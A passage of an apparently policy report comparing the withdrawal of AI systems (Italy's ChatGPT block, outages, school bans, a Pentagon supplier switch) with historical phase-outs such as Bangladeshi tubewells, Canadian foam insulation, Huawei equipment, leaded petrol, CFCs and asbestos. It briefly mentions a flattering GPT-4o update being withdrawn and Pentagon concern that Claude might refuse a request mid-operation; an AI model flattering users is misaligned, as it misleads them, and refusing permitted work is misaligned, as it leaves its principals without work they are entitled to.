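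People in Italy could easily get around the block because ChatGPT ran abroad and only checked where a user seemed to be. But a government can disconnect an agent that issues official certificates from public records, and users cannot restore the connection by changing their apparent location. A state that subsidizes an agent for public services therefore keeps fairly good control over the agent's official functions, but not over the private chatbots people would use for everything else.

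### Outages

Outages are useful to researchers because they take AI away without warning and for reasons unrelated to its quality. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, found that stock trading volume fell significantly while ChatGPT was down. The drop was larger for companies that had just released news, when investors would have had the most to read and summarize. Some investors had therefore come to rely on ChatGPT within about a year of its release, even though they could still have read the news themselves.

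But an outage lasts hours, and people know it will end. Suppose a clerk who writes 30 letters a day with AI loses it for an afternoon, spends the time filing, and writes the missing 15 letters over the next week. An hourly record would show output falling to zero, even though every letter was eventually written. If the AI were never coming back, the clerk would start writing without it that afternoon. Outages therefore probably exaggerate how helpless people would be after a planned withdrawal. Outages also don't last long enough to show slower problems, such as a backlog that grows every week or a lack of staff who can train beginners.

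A delay matters more for trading than for letters, because news loses its value within hours. Delays also matter more for emergency calls and hospital triage. A government deciding where to keep trained people on standby could learn a lot from which tasks stopped and which were only postponed the last time its AI went down.

### The school bans

New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on student use of generative AI in September 2026. Education Week reports that New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles declared a moratorium for all students. These are technology withdrawals because no approved chatbot replaces the old one, but they apply only to students and mostly to schoolwork.

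The Los Angeles school district blocked ChatGPT on its networks and devices in December 2022, and New York City's did the same a few weeks later. New York lifted its block after about four months, and its schools chancellor wrote that the initial reaction had overlooked the technology's potential. During the blocks, students could still use ChatGPT on their own phones.

Compliance with the new bans will be hard to measure for the same reason. A district can count blocked requests on its own network, but it can't detect when a child uses a chatbot for homework at home, so a fall in recorded use might only mean that students had moved their use there. Schools also have to decide what counts as using AI before they can measure it, because search engines and word processors now include it. Supervised tests would be more informative, especially if the districts compared their results with those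 of schools that still allow AI.

The bans have an advantage that the Pentagon lacked, because most younger pupils have no AI-assisted routine to dismantle and their teachers still know how to teach without AI. If the experiments on learners are a good guide, the bans would mainly protect skills that children have yet to acquire, which is much easier than restoring skills that adults have lost.

### Model, supplier and technology compared

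| Withdrawal | Quickest case | Slowest case | What people used instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Days, for the flattering update to GPT-4o | Six months, from GPT-4o's first removal to its retirement | Another model from OpenAI |
| Supplier | Under a week, at several US civilian agencies | Just over seven months, at the Pentagon | ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok |
| Technology | Overnight in Italy, though many users got round the block | The school bans, which have only begun | Their own work, or AI they were not supposed to have |

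How long a withdrawal took depended less on its type than on how much people had built around the AI. OpenAI took longer to change one model than the Treasury took to change suppliers. Withdrawing AI altogether differs from the other types mainly because official access is a poor measure of whether people have stopped using it. Most people who lose one supplier's product have little reason to cheat because they can use a legal substitute, but when all AI is forbidden, the best substitute is usually the forbidden AI itself.

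Nobody has yet removed AI agents from a whole economy. The Pentagon replaced one company's model with three others, Italy blocked a chatbot that could not book or pay for anything, and the school districts are restricting AI use by children, whose work nobody else depends on. If all current agents shared a fault, users would have no rival to move to, and ministries, banks and households would all need people to do the work in the same week. Some of the agents would also be running on freely available models on their users' own computers, where neither a supplier nor a government could switch them off.

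## Subsidised technologies that proved harmful

Governments have had to withdraw other technologies they had subsidised. Public money helped spread tubewells in Bangladesh, foam insulation in Canada, Chinese telephone equipment in the rural United States and diesel cars in Europe. In each case, officials then had to deal with a hazard in something many people already owned. The AI cases so far offer much less evidence about what happens to existing users over several years.

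### Tubewells in Bangladesh

*Identifying the Hidden Costs of a Public Health Success* recounts how the government of Bangladesh, with money and support from UNICEF, promoted tubewells in the 1970s and 1980s to provide clean water and reduce diarrhoea. A tubewell is a narrow pipe sunk into the ground, usually with a hand pump on top. By the late 1990s, there was evidence of natural arsenic in the groundwater of 59 of the country's 64 districts. J-PAL's *Belief Formation of Risks of Arsenic in Bangladesh* cites estimates that between 35 and 77 million people are at risk of drinking unsafe levels, mainly from shallow tubewells. Researchers associate arsenic with cancer, heart disease and skin lesions, and with poorer mental development in children.

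Arsenic in well water has no taste, and one family's well may be dangerous while the neighbour's is safe, so the authorities tested wells and told people the results. *Can information alone change behavior?* (Madajewicz et al., 2007) studied how households responded. Learning that their well was unsafe raised the probability that they changed wells within a year by 37 percentage points, even though those who changed spent fifteen times as long fetching water. People did not change wells without a result for their own. Arsenic levels were unrelated to household characteristics, so the information itself probably caused the change.

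Balasubramanya, Pfaff and colleagues (2014) returned in 2008 to households in the Araihazar region that researchers had interviewed in 2005. Most households that had switched away from unsafe wells by 2005 had not gone back. Others had switched since then, doubling the share of households with unsafe wells that had done so. Some people therefore took years to act on a test result.

Walking to a neighbour's safe tubewell is somewhat like changing AI suppliers, because the family gives up convenience but keeps the technology. If the family goes back to the pond instead, it gives up the technology and loses the protection from germs that the wells were meant to provide.

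*Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water* (Field, Glennerster and Hussam, 2011) tested whether leaving the wells had harmed people's health. In a later version, Buchmann, Field and colleagues (2019) report that the campaign led 20% of the population to leave backyard wells for less convenient sources with a higher risk of faecal contamination. They compared mortality trends between households in the same village that did and did not have a reason to abandon their wells, and found that child mortality after the campaign was 46% higher among those that did.

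Arsenic itself is an unlikely explanation, because these families were also drinking it before the campaign and the comparison is of trends. Some of them kept using their old wells, so the effect on those who switched may be larger than 46%.

In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Buchmann and colleagues add that they found no measurable effect of arsenic on life expectancy in this setting. They think this strengthens the case for giving young children, at least, water from shallow wells even when it may contain arsenic. That conclusion goes further than the result on child deaths. Cancers can take decades to appear, and J-PAL's summary warns that no known level of exposure is completely safe. Still, a small child may die of diarrhoea this month, while an adult may die of cancer in thirty years, and telling the whole family to stop using its well does not account for this difference.

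A ministry could make a similar mistake if it withdrew a faulty AI agent without comparing it with what would replace it now. Suppose the agent gets two benefit claims in a hundred wrong, and the remaining staff, working from old forms, get three wrong. Withdrawing the agent would then add one error per hundred claims, even if the same office made only one error per hundred before it adopted AI.

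Tubewells remain in use throughout Bangladesh. According to J-PAL, the most common way to avoid arsenic is to switch to an uncontaminated well, and the next most common is to build a deeper one. Public money funded the testing campaign, but much of the withdrawal depended on households giving their own time. Many changed only their drinking water, so arsenic remains in food they grow or cook with water from the old well.

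### Foam insulation in Canada

The Canadian government withdrew urea-formaldehyde foam insulation, which may have been doing little harm. Installers pumped the foam into the walls of existing houses, where it set hard. Canada approved it in 1977, when people wanted to save energy, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Foam home insulation* reports that it went into nearly 125,000 homes. The federal Canadian Home Insulation Program paid part of the insulation costs for many of the owners.

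The foam gives off formaldehyde, an irritating gas, as it sets. Canada Mortgage and Housing Corporation's *Urea-Formaldehyde Foam Insulation (UFFI)* (2000) explains that almost all the excess gas escapes within a day or two, but that some installers did the work badly or put foam where it did not belong. People complained, particularly in small, well-sealed homes. The government banned the foam in December 1980. According to the Government of Canada's *Canadian Prohibition of Urea Formaldehyde Foam Insulation*, the ban covers sale, import and advertising, so it did not require anyone to remove installed foam.

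Owners now had a banned product in their homes, often with a government grant behind it. In 1981 the government opened an information centre and began to survey about 2,000 homes with foam and 400 without. Shurb, in *The Canadian UFFI Assistance Program*, reports the results as the centre's director of technical services:

| | Homes with foam | Homes without foam |
|---|---|---|
| Average formaldehyde, parts per million | 0.054 | 0.036 |
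| Homes above the guideline of 0.1 | 10.3% | 2.85% |

Nine in ten homes with foam were within the guideline. The survey found no significant relationship between the amount of gas and people's health, although people who did not go out to work seemed to report more symptoms.

Parliament passed an aid law anyway in August 1982, offering up to $5,000 per home, tax-free. Officials had planned to reserve the full programme for homes that exceeded the guideline or whose occupants had medical problems. After consulting a council of homeowners' groups, they opened it to every single-family home with foam. By April 1985, owners had registered 57,356 homes. If the survey was representative, only about 5,900 of these would have exceeded the guideline. This resembles the policy feedback that Pierson described, except that this constituency wanted the technology removed.

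By then the government had issued 41,000 cheques worth $200 million, an average of almost $4,900. In 84% of cases, or roughly 34,000, the owners had removed some or all of the foam, and most of the others had installed ventilation. The removals took place over a little more than four years and covered just over a quarter of the homes in the Monitor's count.

The owners may have gained little. Average formaldehyde fell from 0.062 to 0.049 parts per million, but it was well within the guideline even before the work. Of the owners who had reported symptoms, 80% said these had eased or gone. But the gas fades with time anyway, and owners who have just had a banned substance removed from their walls expect to feel better. The level rose in 22% of the homes with valid measurements before and after the work. Shurb attributes most of these increases to faulty testing, faulty work or new sources of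 formaldehyde in the house.

Researchers disagreed about the hazard. Norman and Newhouse (1986), in *Health effects of urea formaldehyde foam insulation*, found that most studies claiming to show harm did not meet minimal standards for proving a cause, and that the adequate ones gave little support for the claim. *Health Status of Residents in Homes Insulated with Urea Formaldehyde Foam* reported preliminary results from a study of people in 450 foam homes, who had more symptoms than a control group. Symptoms increased with exposure, and the study also found slight changes in the lining of residents' noses. People may notice more symptoms when they know that their walls contain a banned product, but this would not explain the nasal changes.

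Homeowners in Quebec sued the foam's makers and installers and lost after eight years of trial and appeal. According to a lawyer's column on aaron.ca, the appeal court found no basis for health fears and no justification for removing the foam. *MIUF* (1996), a law firm's note, reports that the court also held the installers' insurers responsible for defending them, so the scare was expensive even for parties that had done nothing wrong. In Ontario, courts usually awarded removal costs to buyers whose sellers had wrongly promised that a house had no foam, but the column stresses that these awards were not based on any danger to health.

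By 2000, Canada Mortgage and Housing Corporation was reporting that homes with foam had no more formaldehyde than others. It advised owners to remove foam only if it was wet or deteriorating. OACIQ, which oversees Quebec's real estate brokers, says in *UFFI* that old foam has little effect on indoor air, but that buyers must still know it will need replacing if it gets wet.

The ban on new foam is easier to defend than the removals. Fresh foam gave off the most gas, so the ban prevented the largest exposures, and builders could use other insulation. The aid for removal came almost two years later and cost up to $5,000 per home. Suppose officials in 1982 saw a 20% chance that the foam still in the walls was seriously harmful. Spending $5,000 on removal would then have been worthwhile only if the remaining harm, should the foam prove harmful, exceeded $25,000 per home. Each year of waiting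 would have done less harm than the last, because the gas was fading, and would have allowed time for better studies.

The same reasoning suggests that a government with weak evidence of a fault in an AI agent should begin with steps it can undo, such as refusing new users or suspending one function. The Canadian case is a poor guide to faults that get worse while officials wait for studies, such as a security hole that criminals are learning to exploit.

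### Huawei and ZTE in rural America

Small telephone companies in the United States bought equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE partly because it was cheap. In *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020), the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, attributed the low prices to likely subsidies from foreign governments.

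American subsidies often paid for the equipment too. Benton's *Huawei helped bring Internet to small-town America* reports that carriers bought it with public money meant to bring internet service to places that larger companies considered unprofitable. Pine Telephone in Oklahoma spent $32 million on a Huawei system, about half of it borrowed from an arm of the Agriculture Department. Pine's general manager said the lender had approved the contract. The lender generally required American equipment at the time but granted exceptions for cost or availability.

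In October 2012, the House Intelligence Committee published an investigation of the two companies. The committee warned American firms not to buy network equipment from them because of the risk of espionage, as Pennington (2012) reported in *US panel*. The warning did not legally bind private buyers. In November 2019, the FCC barred carriers from using its subsidies to buy or maintain the equipment. In March 2020, Congress created a programme to pay for its removal.

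The FCC based its decision on the companies' ties to the Chinese government and on Chinese laws that require them to cooperate with it. It was worried about what the companies might be forced to do, much as the Pentagon was worried that Claude might refuse a request during an operation. Pine's manager accepted the government's judgement of the risk. But Pine had Huawei equipment on more than 140 towers, and he said that removing it would leave his customers without internet.

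Early estimates of the cost of removing and replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment were far too low. A trade association suggested about $1 billion. The first official figure, based on reports from 52 carriers, was $1.84 billion (tlp.law, *FCC Estimates $1.84 Billion Cost to Rip and Replace Huawei/ZTE Equipment*, 2020). The Government Accountability Office recorded that this estimate was for removal within two years. The Congressional Research Service's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program* (2023) covers the carriers' subsequent applications for reimbursement.

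| Date | Sum | Billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | First official estimate | 1.84 |
| December 2020 | Money from Congress | 1.90 |
| February 2022 | Total that carriers applied for | 5.60 |
| July 2022 | Costs that the FCC approved | 4.98 |
| December 2024 | Further borrowing that Congress allowed | 3.08 |

The estimate nearly tripled partly because more companies applied, and the FCC approved 85 of them. Congress had also opened the programme to larger carriers, but this explains little of the increase, because small carriers alone needed $4.70 billion.

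The FCC had too little money for everyone, so it allocated small carriers 39.5% of their approved costs. A carrier's first payment started a one-year deadline for removing all its old equipment. In a letter to Congress, the FCC (2024) reported that it had granted 64 extensions, 52 of them at least partly because of the shortfall. Nearly 40% of participants said they could not finish without more government money. Carriers that replaced their equipment piecemeal also had trouble making the old and new parts work together. Some expected to shut down their networks, in areas where they might be the only mobile broadband provider.

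Small carriers got access to full funding in spring 2025, with a new deadline of 8 May 2026. By 15 June 2026 they had certified 53 of 126 projects (42%) as complete, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). The total in the previous report, from December 2025, was only 13, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). The increase of 40 in about six months suggests that a lack of money had been a serious obstacle, although the approaching deadline probably helped.

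Most carriers that had not finished got extensions. One larger company, Level 3, has until 27 May 2027. Even after the extra borrowing, the FCC could offer it only about 30% of its approved costs. In September, *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List* (Neenan, 2026) again mentioned recent extensions.

Carriers still faced physical obstacles after the program was fully funded. In the latest updates to the FCC, about 35% of carriers reported difficulty getting replacement equipment, twice the share six months earlier. About 15% reported a shortage of workers, about 15% reported weather delays, and 11% reported trouble with permits or site access. An AI rollback would avoid most of these obstacles but could still face a shortage of engineers.

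The FCC also has to check that the equipment is gone. Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear* reports that one carrier could not confirm it had properly destroyed its equipment, and agreed to pay $11,000. Another refused to let inspectors into two sites, and the FCC proposed a $14,000 fine. If regulators find it this hard to account for physical equipment, they will probably find it harder to confirm that no copy of a withdrawn model is still running.

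In September 2026 the FCC used proceeds from a radio spectrum auction to repay the whole $3.08 billion loan, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026). The money came from the winning bidders, but the public still bore the cost because the government could have spent it on something else. The final cost may be lower than the $4.98 billion set aside. By late May the FCC had approved claims of $1.49 billion, less than Congress's first payment, but more than half of the projects were unfinished and further claims will follow.

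### Diesel cars in Europe

For decades, most European governments taxed diesel fuel less than petrol. Several also based car taxes on carbon dioxide emissions, which favoured diesels because they burn less fuel. Diesels grew to about half of new car sales in the European Union. They emitted more nitrogen oxides than petrol cars, which damage the lungs. Health researchers had worried about diesel exhaust long before September 2015, when American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its cars to cheat in emissions tests. Within ten years, diesel's share of new sales fell to about a tenth.

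The cars already on the road lasted much longer. In 2023, about two in five cars in the European Union were still diesels. Even an immediate end to sales would have removed them slowly. If half of all cars are diesels, each car lasts 16 years and nobody buys another diesel, a quarter of all cars will still be diesels after eight years. Some cities barred older diesels from their centres, but governments mostly let people drive their diesels until the cars wore out. Owners lost money when they sold, and people living near busy roads kept breathing the fumes.

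### What the cases share and where they differ

| Case | When officials knew of the hazard | Action on what people already had | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tubewells | 1990s | Tests and advice | Tens of millions of people still at risk |
| Foam | 1980 | Up to $5,000 per home | Foam probably still in most of the homes in 1985 |
| Huawei and ZTE | 2012 | Removal at public expense | 73 of 126 projects unfinished in June 2026 |
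| Diesel | 2015 at the latest | Restrictions in some cities | About 40% of EU cars in 2023 |

In Canada, the United States and Europe, new purchases could fall quickly while the old equipment stayed, as the earlier inequality would predict. Bangladesh is different because the campaign targeted existing users from the start.

Users could seldom judge the hazard themselves. A family could not taste arsenic, and a rural telephone company could not know what a foreign government might order its supplier to do. Canadians could smell formaldehyde in large amounts, but could not tell whether a trace was making them ill. Somebody else had to investigate and tell them. In Bangladesh, many people then switched to other wells, even though this was a considerable burden. Their response suggests that telling an AI agent's users what had happened to their own records would be more effective than a general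 warning.

None of the governments seems to have set aside money for removal when it paid for adoption. Yet people who need a subsidy to adopt a technology are also the least likely to be able to afford a replacement. Rural American carriers served places where a network barely covered its costs, so an order to replace their networks without compensation might have shut those networks down. A government that gives free AI agents to people who cannot afford them should expect to pay again if it has to move those people to something else.

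It is harder to say how much of the delay the original subsidies caused. Foam is equally difficult to remove from a wall whether the owner or the government paid for it. The subsidies probably put the technologies into more homes and networks, but there is no comparison group to show how many people would have bought them anyway. The FCC's records might help, because its programme is open to carriers however they paid for their equipment. If carriers that had used federal money took longer than others to replace similar networks, that would be evidence that the subsidy itself made withdrawal harder.

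The cases differed most in what people could use instead. American carriers could buy equivalent equipment from other manufacturers, and European drivers could choose a petrol car, but a Bangladeshi family with no safe well nearby might have only a pond. Replacing an AI supplier is usually more like the American and European cases. Removing AI from an office that has lost its trained staff would be more like the Bangladeshi one, where the increase in child deaths is a reason to look for a safe alternative before telling people to give up what they have.

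## Entrenched technologies withdrawn by law

Leaded petrol, CFCs and asbestos were cheap and useful, and industries had formed around them. Governments have nevertheless ended most uses of all three, at least in some countries. Germany also closed its nuclear power stations, at a cost that economists still dispute. These withdrawals have lasted long enough to show what happens after the first few years.

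### Leaded petrol

American oil refineries began adding lead compounds to petrol in the 1920s as a cheap way to raise its *octane*, or resistance to igniting too early, which allows more powerful engines. The lead also got into the air, where it harmed children's mental development and raised adults' blood pressure. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) removed lead from petrol between 1974 and 1996.

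The withdrawal of leaded petrol began as a way to protect catalytic converters, which lead ruins. New cars had these converters from the 1975 model year to clean their exhaust, so the EPA required most petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel and carmakers to fit fuel inlets that accepted only unleaded nozzles. Anyone who bought a new car switched to unleaded petrol without having to think about lead. Older cars kept using leaded petrol until they wore out.

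From 1979, the EPA also limited how much lead refineries could use. By the early 1980s, lead in petrol had fallen by about 80%, and the Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits. Makers of lead additives argued that the rules were unnecessary because lead was disappearing anyway. But new evidence that lead harmed health came out in 1982, and the refiners were divided. Large companies that had already paid for new equipment wanted their competitors to face the same rules. According to *Leading the Charge*, a study of the politics, public opinion was also firmly against deregulation. The EPA tightened the limits instead of relaxing them.

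To help small refineries, the EPA let companies trade lead credits. Suppose the limit is 1.1 grams of lead per gallon, and two refineries each make 100 million gallons of leaded petrol in a quarter. One has modern equipment and uses 0.6 grams per gallon, while the other uses 1.6. Together they average 1.1, so they comply if the second buys credits for 50 million grams from the first. At the early price of less than a cent per gram, this would cost it under $500,000. In 1985, refineries could also keep unused credits for the following two years, when the limit would be only 0.1 grams. They kept credits for 10.6 billion grams, and Newell and Rogers estimate that this option alone saved the industry over $225 million.

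Trading also made cheating easier. Service stations began adding alcohol to leaded petrol, which lowered its average lead content, and selling the resulting credits. About 600 of these blenders were soon reporting trades to the EPA, which had expected to supervise about 250 refineries. Some traders claimed credits for petrol that did not exist, and traders could resell a false credit several times before anyone noticed. In 1987, after the EPA began auditing refineries, it proposed more than $54 million in penalties.

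The limits on refineries account for about 36% of the fall in lead between 1979 and 1988, and the replacement of old cars for most of the rest. That replacement was also partly a result of the law, since new cars needed unleaded fuel only to meet government exhaust standards. The EPA estimated in 1985 that its strictest limit would cost refineries $608 million in 1986 and bring benefits of $7.8 billion. Excluding the effects on blood pressure, the estimated benefits were still about three times the cost.

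Federal oil controls in the 1970s had strengthened the opposition to the lead limits by subsidizing small refineries. The number of refineries grew from 268 to 324, most of them small, and small refineries then became some of the main opponents of the limits. When the government ended the controls in 1981, the number fell back within two years. This gives some support for ending a subsidy before trying to withdraw what it paid for, although the small refineries kept opposing the limits until the end.

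Japan became the first country to ban leaded petrol completely in 1986, according to Our World in Data. The EPA waited until 1996 to ban the last traces of lead, because it worried that some older engines needed them. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in 2021. DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021) reports a United Nations Environment Programme estimate that the worldwide effort prevents 1.2 million early deaths a year. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

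### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays, filled foams and cleaned electronics. They don't catch fire or poison people, which made them safer than the refrigerants they replaced. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

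Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. It initially required richer countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. As the evidence strengthened and substitutes improved, members agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000, then moved the deadline up to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

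The producers also changed their position. DuPont, the largest, had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely, but it resumed the research in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. The few chemical companies that dominated the market could expect to sell the replacements, so they had less to lose from the withdrawal than the makers of lead additives, whose customers mostly switched to different refining methods.

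A government could ask for an *essential-use exemption* for a use that was necessary for health or safety, or critical to society, and had no feasible alternative. Asthma inhalers were the most important example. The last CFC inhalers left the American market at the end of 2013, 18 years after the general phase-out. The replacements worked but were under patent. Jena and colleagues (2015) found that American patients with private insurance paid an average of under $14 for an inhaler of a common asthma drug in 2004, and $25 just after the ban on its CFC version.

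In 1990, before most of the conversions began, richer countries set up a fund to pay poorer ones the extra cost of converting their factories away from ozone-depleting chemicals. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion. By contrast, the American carriers replacing Huawei equipment had to start with less than half the money they needed.

Production of CFCs has almost ended, and a 2022 United Nations assessment projected that Antarctic ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066. Recovery is slow because some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for a century. Old refrigerators and foams also still leak them, since the Montreal Protocol limits production and trade but does not make owners give up their equipment. Some of the first substitutes still damaged ozone a little, and others are powerful greenhouse gases that governments agreed in 2016 to phase down.

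Scientists can check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018, they reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Scientists then used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. After the Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, emissions fell again.

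### Asbestos

Asbestos is a group of heat-resistant, fibrous minerals that can cause cancer decades after people breathe in the fibres. American use fell from a peak of 803,000 tons in 1973 to 50 tons by 2025, according to the US Geological Survey summary *Asbestos* (Flanagan, 2026). Nearly all of this decline happened without a general ban.

The EPA tried to ban almost all asbestos products in 1989. Two years later, a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban, ruling that the EPA had not supported it with substantial evidence (Morgan Lewis, *EPA Announces Ban on Chrysotile Asbestos*, 2024). The court also thought the EPA should have considered less burdensome measures more carefully. In 2016, Congress dropped the requirement that the EPA choose the least burdensome measure.

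In the meantime, lawsuits did much of what the ban was meant to do. In 1973, the court that would later strike down the ban upheld an insulation worker's claim, and many more claims followed. Flanagan attributes the decline in asbestos use to concerns about health and liability, which led manufacturers to replace it with other materials. Courts made companies pay costs that had fallen on their workers. But the lawsuits came many years after the disease, when millions of people had already breathed in the fibres.

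In 2024, the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American industry still used. The main users were eight chlorine plants, although two-thirds of American chlorine already came from processes without asbestos (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2024). The EPA still gave the plants long deadlines. A company has five years to convert its first plant to a particular asbestos-free process, eight for its second and 12 for its third, according to Chemistry World. The last chlorine plants have until 2036, and a few gaskets used in disposing of nuclear material have until 2037, 48 years after the first attempt at a ban.

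The ban is in force, but no court has ruled on its merits. On 19 November 2026, the appeals court that had struck down the earlier ban dismissed every challenge to the new one because none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule harmed them (Engelhardt, 2026, *Texas Chemistry Council versus United States Environmental Protection Agency*). Chemical companies thought the ban went too far, while a union and public health groups thought it left too many people exposed (Gelman, 2026, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*).

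In September, the same court had struck down an EPA rule on another chemical, methylene chloride (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*). The asbestos deadlines could also be extended. Olin, one of the last users, dropped its own lawsuit in 2026 but has asked for two more years (Bloomberg Law, *Olin Drops Lawsuit Opposing EPA's Chrysotile Asbestos Rule*).

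Banning new asbestos does not remove what is already in floor tiles, ceilings and pipe insulation. EPA (2024) found that this asbestos poses an unreasonable risk, chiefly to people who cut, sand or demolish the materials. EPA considers it harmless to the people in the building if nobody disturbs it. Careless removal can be more dangerous than leaving it in place, so owners often seal it and keep a record of where it is. The rest of the world used about 930,000 tons of new asbestos in 2025, mostly in building materials that will need the same care for decades.

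### The German nuclear exit

Germany has given up nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, the government reversed a recent decision to extend the lives of the country's 17 reactors. Eight closed that year. The last three closed in April 2023, a few months late because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had caused an energy crisis.

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimate that the phase-out cost Germany between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. They trained a model on hourly records from 2010 to 2019 to predict how much electricity each power station would produce, given demand, fuel prices and the supply of wind and solar power. They then reran the model as though the reactors had stayed open. The model's hourly predictions for individual stations were rough, but its yearly averages were close to the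 real figures.

The comparison suggested that coal-fired stations and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. Most of the cost came from deaths caused by air pollution, so German residents bore more of it than the companies that owned the reactors, which received about €2.4 billion in government compensation in 2021.

The result depends on how much wind and solar power Germany would have built if it had kept its reactors. In his main case, Jarvis (2020), in *Studies in Empirical Policy Evaluation*, assumes that the exit added 30 terawatt-hours of renewable electricity a year by 2020, about 8% of the demand left for other sources. He also tests zero and 60 terawatt-hours. The estimated cost ranges from €1.4 billion to €8.7 billion a year, depending on this assumption and the value placed on damage to health. An early version by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) put it at $12 billion.

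Supporters of the exit reject the comparison with a Germany that closed its coal plants first. Energy Transition's *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously* (2019) points out that emissions from electricity fell while the reactors were closing, and calls the alternative "revisionist history". Emissions did fall, but they might have fallen further with the reactors running. A more serious objection is that Germany might then have built fewer wind and solar farms. In his highest case, Jarvis attributes twice as many of these farms to the exit as in his main case, and he still finds that the exit had a cost.

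Other estimates differ even more. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), a report by the campaign group WePlanet, attributes 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 24,000 early deaths to the phase-out. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* estimates 230 million tonnes and 5,800 deaths, about a quarter of WePlanet's figures. The two may cover different periods, but a gap this wide suggests different assumptions about what would have happened without the phase-out.

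The benefits are harder to estimate because they consist mainly of accidents that did not happen. If a severe accident cost a trillion euros, avoiding such accidents would be worth €3 billion a year only if the closed reactors would otherwise have had one about every 330 years. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that officials could justify the exit only by greatly overestimating the risk or the cost. In a 2015 survey, however, 81% of Germans supported the exit. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, suggests that people remember Chernobyl but cannot trace a particular death from air pollution to a particular coal plant. By April 2023, when energy prices were high, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59% thought closing the last reactors was wrong.

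An official deciding whether to withdraw an AI agent because of a rare but catastrophic risk would face the same problem. Withdrawal would cause backlogs and complaints within weeks, but if it prevented a catastrophe, no one would be able to observe that.

### Weakening the old as well as supporting the new

Bruno Turnheim and Frank Geels (2012) examined the British coal industry from 1913 to 1997. It declined under several pressures that built up over decades, including cheaper fuels, laws against smoke and the loss of political support. For a long time, governments responded by protecting the industry. People may therefore credit a single law with a withdrawal that was already under way, as the makers of lead additives claimed had happened with lead.

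Paula Kivimaa and Florian Kern (2016) argue that governments need to deliberately weaken an old technology as well as support a new one. They list four ways to weaken the old technology: taxes or limits on it, changes to the basic rules of its market, an end to its subsidies, and less influence for its industry over policy. They found that energy-saving policies in Finland and the United Kingdom included many measures that supported new technologies and far fewer that weakened old ones.

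The American government used at least two of the four methods against lead. The EPA limited its use from 1979, and in 1981 the government ended the oil controls that had favoured small refineries. The same methods can describe what subsidised AI does to unaided work. A free AI agent draws people away from staffed counters, and if the ministry pays for the agent by closing those counters, the government is phasing out its own fallback, perhaps without having decided to.

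### Eight withdrawals compared

The table also includes the four subsidised technologies from the previous section. The times run from the first binding rule, or from the discovery of the hazard where there was no such rule.

| Case | Was a substitute ready? | Could people measure the harm? | Producers | Existing stock | Who received compensation? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, US | Yes, but it cost more | Yes, in blood | About 250 refineries | Old cars wore out | Nobody, but refineries could trade | 22 years |
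| CFCs | For some uses | Yes, in the atmosphere | A few large companies | Mostly left in use | Poorer countries | 9 years in richer countries, 23 in poorer ones |
| Asbestos, US | For most uses | Yes, decades later | Many | Mostly left in buildings | Sick workers, through the courts | 48 years, if deadlines hold |
| German nuclear power | Partly, with more coal | Hard to estimate | Four main owners | All reactors closed | Owners | 12 years |
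| Tubewells, Bangladesh | For households near a safe well | Yes, with a test | Many | Many still in use | Nobody | Unfinished after 25 years |
| Foam insulation, Canada | Yes | Disputed | Many installers | Removal optional | Homeowners | Sales ended at once, removals took over 4 years |
| Huawei and ZTE, US | Yes | No public measure | Two | Removal compulsory | Carriers, in part | At least 7 years |
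| Diesel cars, Europe | Yes | Yes, in air and exhaust | Many | Cars wore out | Mostly nobody | Unfinished after 10 years |

In two of the eight cases, governments forced owners to give up technology they already had. In both, the owners were companies with a limited number of known sites, and public money covered at least part of their losses. In the other six, governments stopped new sales and waited, or left the decision to the owners. No government in these cases made millions of households give up something they were already using.

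Clear evidence of harm does not seem to have made withdrawals more thorough. Officials went furthest with the reactors and the Chinese equipment, where they feared a disaster or an attack that had not happened. Blood tests could show the effects of lead, yet drivers went on using leaded fuel for two decades. This may be a coincidence, since there are only eight cases, but it suggests that a government might withdraw an AI service more readily over a frightening possibility than over steady, well-measured damage.

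### How far the successes can be trusted

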